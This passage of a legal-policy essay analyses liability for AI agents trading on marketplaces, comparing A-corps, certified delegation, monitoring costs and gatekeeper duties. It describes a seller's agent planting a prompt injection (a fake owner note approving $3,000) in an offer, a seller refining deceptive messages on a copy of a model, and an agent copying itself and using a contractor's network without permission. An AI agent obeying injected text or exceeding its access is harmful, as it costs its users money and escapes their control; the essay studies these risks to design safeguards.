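A register could also record an agent's past conduct. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite economic models in which permanent records draw buyers towards a few agents with long, good histories, which would make it hard for a better new agent to find work.

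### Companies run by agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that agents are too hard to tell apart for registration alone to work. They imagine a user who accepts an offer to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

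Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their names. Every legally binding act would carry the company's digital certificate. An AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate, for example to spend up to $200 on network equipment. The company would be responsible for anything an agent did with its certificate, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which copy of an AI was at fault.

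Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave better than unregistered agents. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it should avoid acts that could lose the company its assets. Companies with careless managers should eventually run out of money and disappear.

The main weakness of Arbel and colleagues' A-corp proposal is limited liability, under which owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If an owner put $500 into an A-corp and its agents caused a $31,000 loss, the victim might recover only $500. Arbel and colleagues reply that existing doctrines sometimes make owners pay more, but a victim would have to win that argument in court. A minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance would protect victims more reliably.

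The prediction about better behaviour is also uncertain. It requires agents to pursue reasonably stable goals, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. Even if bad A-corps do eventually fail, they will already have harmed people.

### Certified delegation and duties of care

A different approach gives each party a duty that matches what it can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes digital credentials that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A certifier could test whether providers and platforms handle these credentials properly. The law could then make the provider responsible for keeping its agent within the user's limits, the platform for checking those limits, and the account holder for setting them and cancelling access when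 something goes wrong.

Suppose an account holder cancels an agent's access at noon and the agent spends $400 at 12:05. The platform would pay if it had received the cancellation, and the provider would pay if it had failed to pass the cancellation on. If the account holder had noticed strange purchases a week earlier and done nothing, she would bear some of the earlier losses. The law treats lost bank cards similarly, and courts could apply these rules without studying how the agent reasons.

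A credential such as an AP2 mandate doesn't help assign responsibility when an agent stays within its limits but still buys the wrong thing, because nobody in the chain has broken a duty.

Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" approach, which looks for fault in the choices people made about an agent's goals and safeguards, could help with harms that credentials don't reveal. Under this approach, letting agents interact on a platform without moderation would count as a safety decision. The operator could not defend it as neutral and would have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

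A marketplace that lets agents exchange free text could instead restrict them to a form with fields for the item, price and delivery date, which would leave much less room for a prompt injection. But the form might prevent a hire company from offering a cheaper Friday delivery. A court would have to weigh the fraud prevented against the useful bargains lost.

The best objection to such a vague duty is that operators would be judged in hindsight. After a fraud, almost any filter the operator didn't use will seem like an obvious precaution, so operators may block unusual but honest agents to avoid liability. American courts would probably need a new statute before they imposed the duty widely, because *Taamneh* shows how reluctant they are to hold companies liable for failing to act. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by listing a few required precautions, such as scanning for known attacks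 and acting on complaints within a set time.

### Reversing and holding trades

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents. Some would link an agent's actions to its user or provider. Others would collect incident reports or reverse harmful actions. Any marketplace could use these systems, so a fraud report from one could warn the others, as IBIA's alerts warn bookmakers.

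Reversal is the most useful part for a victim, but it would not work for x402 payments or data files. It also requires giving someone the power to take money back, and they could make mistakes or favour large customers. The system still needs a rule on who bears the loss, because if the wedding couple get their $900 back after the hire company has delivered the chairs, the company has lost $900.

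*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes catching more harm before a trade is complete. Automated systems would monitor transactions in real time and could hold suspicious ones, and people would review the difficult cases. A hold is less drastic than a ban and can protect the buyer's money while someone checks the seller.

False alarms are the biggest difficulty. Suppose a marketplace handles a million trades a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest trades. It would hold 900 fraudulent trades and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the held trades would be honest. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours a day. The operator could hold only trades above $500, for instance, but fraudsters would then have a reason to price their trades just below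 that.

### Guidance from the EU, the UK and Singapore

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, its main proposal on fault-based claims. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss. Without it, national law largely governs purely financial losses between agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of important components. But most shopping agents are not high-risk under the Act, and when an agent meets a stranger's agent in the middle of a task, the two agents' makers have no such agreement.

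In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that autonomous AI could create "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for a harm. It discussed giving some AI systems legal personality as a radical option but did not recommend it. Regulators have applied existing law to the companies that use agents. The Information Commissioner's Office said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data, but acknowledged that long supply chains make it harder to tell who is responsible for what. In March the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to consumers, even if another company supplied the agent. A British couple misled by the hire company's agent could therefore hold the hire company responsible. This guidance doesn't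 help if the company is fictitious, or if the couple's own agent made the mistake.

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to require human approval for risky or hard-to-reverse actions, and to agree in advance which duties belong to developers, suppliers, deployers and users. The framework is voluntary and creates no right to compensation. Its advice on dividing duties by contract works best when a company chooses its suppliers, as when a bank buys an agent from one firm and its tools from another. On an open marketplace, the bank's agent may deal with hundreds of agents whose owners have no contract with the bank, so the marketplace's terms would have to assign those duties.

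## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Someone has to decide how much the operator of an open marketplace must do about other people's wrongs. Courts and legislatures reached very different answers for the earlier intermediaries.

| Intermediary | What it controlled | What it knew | How it earned money | What it owed, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Accounts and recommendations | That ISIS used the site, but not that it planned this attack | Advertising | Nothing to the victim's family |
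| Cox | Internet connections | Which connections people had used for piracy | Flat monthly fees | Nothing to the music companies, because it did not intend the piracy |
| Amazon | Orders, payments and often delivery | Irrelevant under strict liability | A fee on each sale | Compensation to buyers injured by defective products in California, but not in Texas if it never owned them |
| British betting firms | Accounts and betting limits | Each customer's bets and losses | Customers' losses, or commission on an exchange | Monitoring and reporting, to the regulator; little to customers beyond specific promises |
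| First Data and Paddle | Merchants' access to card payments | Complaints and chargebacks about particular merchants | A fee on each payment | A duty not to help merchants they knew were fraudulent, which the FTC enforces |
| British banks | Accounts and transfers | Often nothing about the fraud | Banking in general, seldom the transfer itself | Refunds to many tricked customers, even without fault |
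| US stock exchanges | Members' access and trading | Orders and trades on their own market | Trading fees and sales of data | Policing of members, to the SEC; no damages to investors for doing it badly |
| Silk Road | Listings, sellers' rules and escrow | That people mainly traded drugs | Commission on each sale | Obedience to criminal law, which Ulbricht broke by running the site |
| Tornado Cash | The website, but not the pools | That some of the money came from crime, the jury found | The project's own tokens, according to prosecutors | Obedience to criminal law, though Storm is contesting his conviction |

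Knowledge alone doesn't explain these results. Cox knew more about its customers' piracy than a British bank usually knows about a fraudulent transfer, yet Cox owed nothing and the bank must pay. Fees don't explain them either, since Amazon earned money from sales in both California and Texas, but courts there reached opposite conclusions about its liability.

The duties to monitor in these cases came from statutes and regulators. Courts enforced those duties and sometimes made a company pay for a harm, but they did not create a general duty to look for wrongdoing. An agent marketplace in the United States is therefore unlikely to have such a duty unless a legislature or regulator imposes one.

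### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

One way to decide when to impose such a duty, drawn from economic theory, is to identify the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) contrasts this approach with a standard test for negligence, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A court has to estimate all three amounts to apply that test. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That party bears the loss and can decide which precautions are worth buying.

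To use the figures from their example, suppose an agent caught in a loop will waste $100 on weather forecasts. Its wallet provider could prevent this with a $5 spending cap, and the user could prevent it by spending $50 worth of time checking payments. If the law denies all compensation to careless users, the provider may skip the cap and leave the user to prevent the loss, which costs $45 more.

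In a fraud, the cheapest cost avoider is usually the fraudster, who only has to refrain from lying. In *Foundations For Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) accept this but point out that online fraudsters are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. They think the case for platform liability is strongest when the victims never used the platform, because a platform loses no customers when outsiders are harmed. A platform has some reason to protect its users because they can leave, but only if they notice the danger, and the café owner doesn't know she is overpaying for beans.

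The theory fits the California case about a laptop battery sold on Amazon, whose seller never appeared in court, but not the Twitter case. The man killed in the Istanbul nightclub was the kind of bystander whose claim Spier and Van Loo consider strongest, yet his family lost. Politics may explain part of this. Film studios and their allies helped shape a 1998 statute that protects platforms from copyright claims if they remove pirated material after a complaint. People harmed by other online content had no comparable lobby when Congress passed Section 230.

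### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should penalise private parties for failing to stop other people's misconduct. A gatekeeper, in this sense, can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which amount to these questions:

- Is the misconduct serious, and are workable penalties too weak to deter the wrongdoers? The answer is clearly yes for anonymous sellers of stolen card numbers, but not for an agent that merely bargains hard.
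- Does the gatekeeper lack enough reason of its own to act? A betting exchange, for example, has less reason than a bookmaker to catch match-fixers.
- Can the gatekeeper stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer would prefer to deal with someone else? A fraudster who changes British banks meets the same refund rule, but a seller can switch to an x402 facilitator that doesn't screen payments.
- Can legal rules get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost? Chargebacks gave Paddle cheap evidence about PC Vark, and x402 payments don't produce any.

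Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A bouncer turns bad customers away, a chaperone supervises them over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports them to the authorities. A processor that closes a merchant's account is a bouncer, while a British betting firm that tracks a customer's losses is closer to a chaperone. Because a chaperone needs much more information than a bouncer, a marketplace that carries the bargaining between agents might do this job, but a relay with access only to payment data could not.

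### When monitoring is worth its cost

Whether the cost of monitoring is reasonable depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000,000 trades a month and each fraud costs the victim $200. Monitoring costs $50,000 a month, catches 60% of frauds, and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest trades at a cost of $5 each.

| | If 0.1% of trades are fraudulent | If 0.05% of trades are fraudulent |
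|---|---:|---:|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 500 |
| Frauds stopped | 600 | 300 |
| Losses prevented | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of monitoring | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of blocking honest trades | About $25,000 | About $25,000 |
| Net result | Gain of about $45,000 | Loss of about $15,000 |

The break-even rate is about 0.06%, or roughly 625 frauds a month. An operator would find it hard to tell whether its own rate was above or below that. If it investigated 10,000 trades at random, it could expect to find five frauds at a rate of 0.05% and seven at 0.07%, a difference that could easily be chance.

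The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders and the value of privacy. If each fraud also cost someone outside the marketplace $50, monitoring would roughly break even at the lower rate. Privacy counts against monitoring. The $45,000 gain is only 4.5 cents a trade, so it would disappear if traders valued keeping their negotiations private at five cents a trade.

Some fraudsters will also move to another marketplace, so part of the gain is offset by losses elsewhere. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang argues that this can lead competing banks to check customers more than is worthwhile, because each wants to be stricter than its rivals.

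### Over-blocking, small operators and box-ticking

Strict liability can lead to over-blocking. With the same figures, suppose the operator must refund every victim and fraud is at the lower rate of 0.05%. Monitoring saves the operator $60,000 in refunds and costs it $50,000, so it will monitor. Everyone together is still $15,000 worse off, because the honest traders it blocks lose $25,000 and the operator doesn't have to compensate them. Banks that drop lawful customers in risky industries may be making a similar calculation.

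Wu (2011) discusses the over-blocking of speech, or "collateral censorship", and argues that immunity is the wrong remedy when an intermediary has the same interests as the original speaker. By the same reasoning, a marketplace that sells through its own agent has a weaker case for protection, since it loses the profit when it blocks a sale. Spier and Van Loo would consider the danger of over-blocking when choosing between fault and strict liability and when setting damages, but they don't think it justifies a general exemption. They also note that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automatically. Automation makes monitoring affordable at that scale, though many commentators think such systems also remove lawful material.

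Monitoring costs can also favour large firms. If the $50,000 is a fixed cost, a marketplace with 100,000 trades a month would lose about $40,000 a month by monitoring, even at the higher fraud rate. It would need about 526,000 trades a month to break even. *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, proposes a duty of care that accounts for a platform's size and costs. Under this proposal, platforms that followed certified standards could have most lawsuits dismissed early. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, warn that certification of agents can become a barrier to entry or come under the control of established companies.

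Certified standards also invite box-ticking. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, observes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, criticise giving companies credit for hiring outside compliance experts who have little to fear if they do poor work. Eckstein and Shapira would give that credit only if the experts risked liability or at least had to be open about their work. ClawHub still showed one malicious skill as having passed its checks after a security firm exposed it. A standard should therefore require an operator to act on credible reports even when its own scan found nothing.

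### A steward, a payment relay and a marketplace

The cheapest cost avoider test and Kraakman's conditions give different answers for different parts of an agent market.

| Factor | Protocol steward | Hosted payment relay | Marketplace that ranks sellers and holds escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop one bad trade | None | Can refuse the payment | Can delist the seller or hold the money |
| Evidence it has | Reports of flaws in the protocol | Payer, payee, amount and timing | Offers, complaints, past sales and often the bargaining |
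| Gain from a bad trade | Usually none | Perhaps a fee | Commission, and perhaps payment for a higher ranking |
| How a wrongdoer can avoid it | Use an old version or another protocol | Use a relay that doesn't check | Move elsewhere, but lose its ranking and reviews |
| Duties that fit | Fix known security flaws and warn users | Enforce spending limits, screen for sanctions and act on credible reports | Identify sellers, compare complaints about each one and hold disputed payments |

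The steward can't monitor trades, but it is the cheapest cost avoider for a flaw in the protocol, since one correction can protect everyone who installs it.

The relay can easily detect that an agent has bought the same forecast 100,000 times, but it can't determine whether the forecast was accurate. Requiring it to check would mean collecting much more information about its customers.

When a seller commits fraud, the marketplace meets most of Kraakman's conditions. It can compare complaints from buyers who don't know one another, and it still holds the money while the goods are on their way. But it is a poor choice to bear the loss when a user's agent books flights for the wrong weekend. The agent provider is a better choice because it has the user's instructions and can make the agent ask before it buys anything nonrefundable.

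### A manipulated purchase

When one agent manipulates another, several of these parties could have prevented the loss. Suppose a bakery owner tells her agent to buy a used oven for about $2,200. The seller's agent sends an offer containing a prompt injection, a fake note from the owner approving $3,000. Her agent agrees to pay $3,000 for an oven worth $2,200. The marketplace holds the money for three days, then releases it. She discovers the trick on the fourth day, after the seller has disappeared. Two other buyers had reported the same seller a week earlier.

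Wagman lists five parties who could bear the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted: the user, the agent provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. If the seller here could be found and could pay, the choice among the others would matter much less, because whoever refunded the bakery could recover the $800 from the seller.

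A fault rule would examine what each party did. Yao would consider a developer or deployer potentially liable if it let an agent negotiate payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step suited to the risk. A user who knowingly gave the agent unlimited authority could bear part of the loss. The marketplace might be at fault for ignoring the two reports, although after *Taamneh* an American court might want a statute that required the marketplace to act. A court might assign 70% of the fault to the seller, 20% to the bakery's agent provider and 10% to the marketplace. In many US states, defendants often pay only their own shares, so nobody else would cover the seller's 70%.

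A strict rule could be a statute that makes marketplaces refund all losses from fraud by their sellers. A shared-loss rule could be modeled on Britain's refunds for bank customers. The bakery would bear the first $100, and its agent provider and the marketplace would split the rest.

| Party | Fault rule | Strict rule | Shared-loss rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bakery | $560 | $0 | $100 |
| Bakery's agent provider | $160 | $0 | $350 |
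| Marketplace | $80 | $800 | $350 |
| Payment relay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Protocol steward | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the fault rule, the bakery bears most of the loss and would also have to pay to sue over $240. The strict rule is much simpler and gives the marketplace a reason to demand deposits from new sellers. But it gives the agent provider no reason to fix an agent that treats a seller's text as instructions from its owner.

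The shared-loss rule gives both companies a reason to act, though a weaker one. Suppose a $500 precaution would have prevented the $800 loss. Neither company would spend $500 alone to save $350, and they may have no contract for sharing the cost. The rule would work best for cheap precautions, such as a spending cap or a scan for known prompt injections.

Under all three rules, the bakery would need evidence of the false note. Payment protocols don't supply it because they sign the transaction but not the decision behind it (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026). The marketplace carried the message and could keep a copy, which is another reason to give it some responsibility.

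Suppose the seller's agent planted no false note but exploited the other agent's bargaining habits, as the coffee seller's agent did. This might not count as wrongdoing under a fault rule, and refund schemes for fraud would not apply. Changing how the agents bargain may help more than liability would. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which direct negotiation between agents produced lopsided results, and suggests using auctions and other established market designs to decide who gets what. If several sellers had to submit sealed offers for the oven, bargaining habits would matter much less.

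### Where the comparisons break down

Agents act too quickly for rules that take effect only after a complaint. If a seller's agent completes ten fraudulent trades a minute and the operator takes an hour to read the first complaint, buyers will have lost money on 600 trades by then. Limits set in advance, like those American brokers must place on stock orders, are more useful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, so a company that deploys an agent should limit the agent's authority beforehand and be able to withdraw it.

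A betting firm knows its customers and a stock exchange knows its members, but an agent marketplace may know its principals only by a cryptographic key. If it must refund victims and can't recover the money from sellers, it becomes an insurer. In the monitoring example with 0.1% fraud, the $80,000 in missed fraud and the $50,000 monitoring cost would come to 13 cents a trade, which honest users might gladly pay. But guaranteed refunds would tempt someone to run both the buyer's and the seller's agents, stage a fraud and claim the money, so a strict rule needs identity checks on both sides.

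The older cases have no close equivalent to copies of one model acting for both buyer and seller. A dishonest seller could test messages on its own copy until one worked, then send that message to every buyer whose agent ran on the same model. A thousand buyers might be deceived at once, which would strain an insurer that expected losses to be spread out. The model's developer may be the cheapest cost avoider, even if it sees none of the trades, because one correction to the model could protect all those buyers.

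Agents are also harder to punish because they can be copied. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's act to a person, from "thick" identification, which separates one AI actor from another. Suspending one dishonest agent achieves little if an identical copy can replace it, but suspending every agent that runs on the same model also shuts out honest sellers.

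Long chains of delegation make it harder to say who should have checked a trade. Tuch notes that several gatekeepers on one transaction can leave gaps and duplicate one another's work. Suppose a purchase passes through four companies, each of which catches 60% of frauds and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest trades. If their checks are fully independent, together they catch about 97% of frauds and block about 2% of honest trades. If all four use the same scanner, they still catch only 60% of frauds, and each may assume the other three have looked more carefully.

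Mukherjee and Chang describe a harder case, in which an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents on a shared platform. A log might then record exactly what the agent did without identifying any one person whose choice explains it, so they would have a court examine the platform operator's decisions too.
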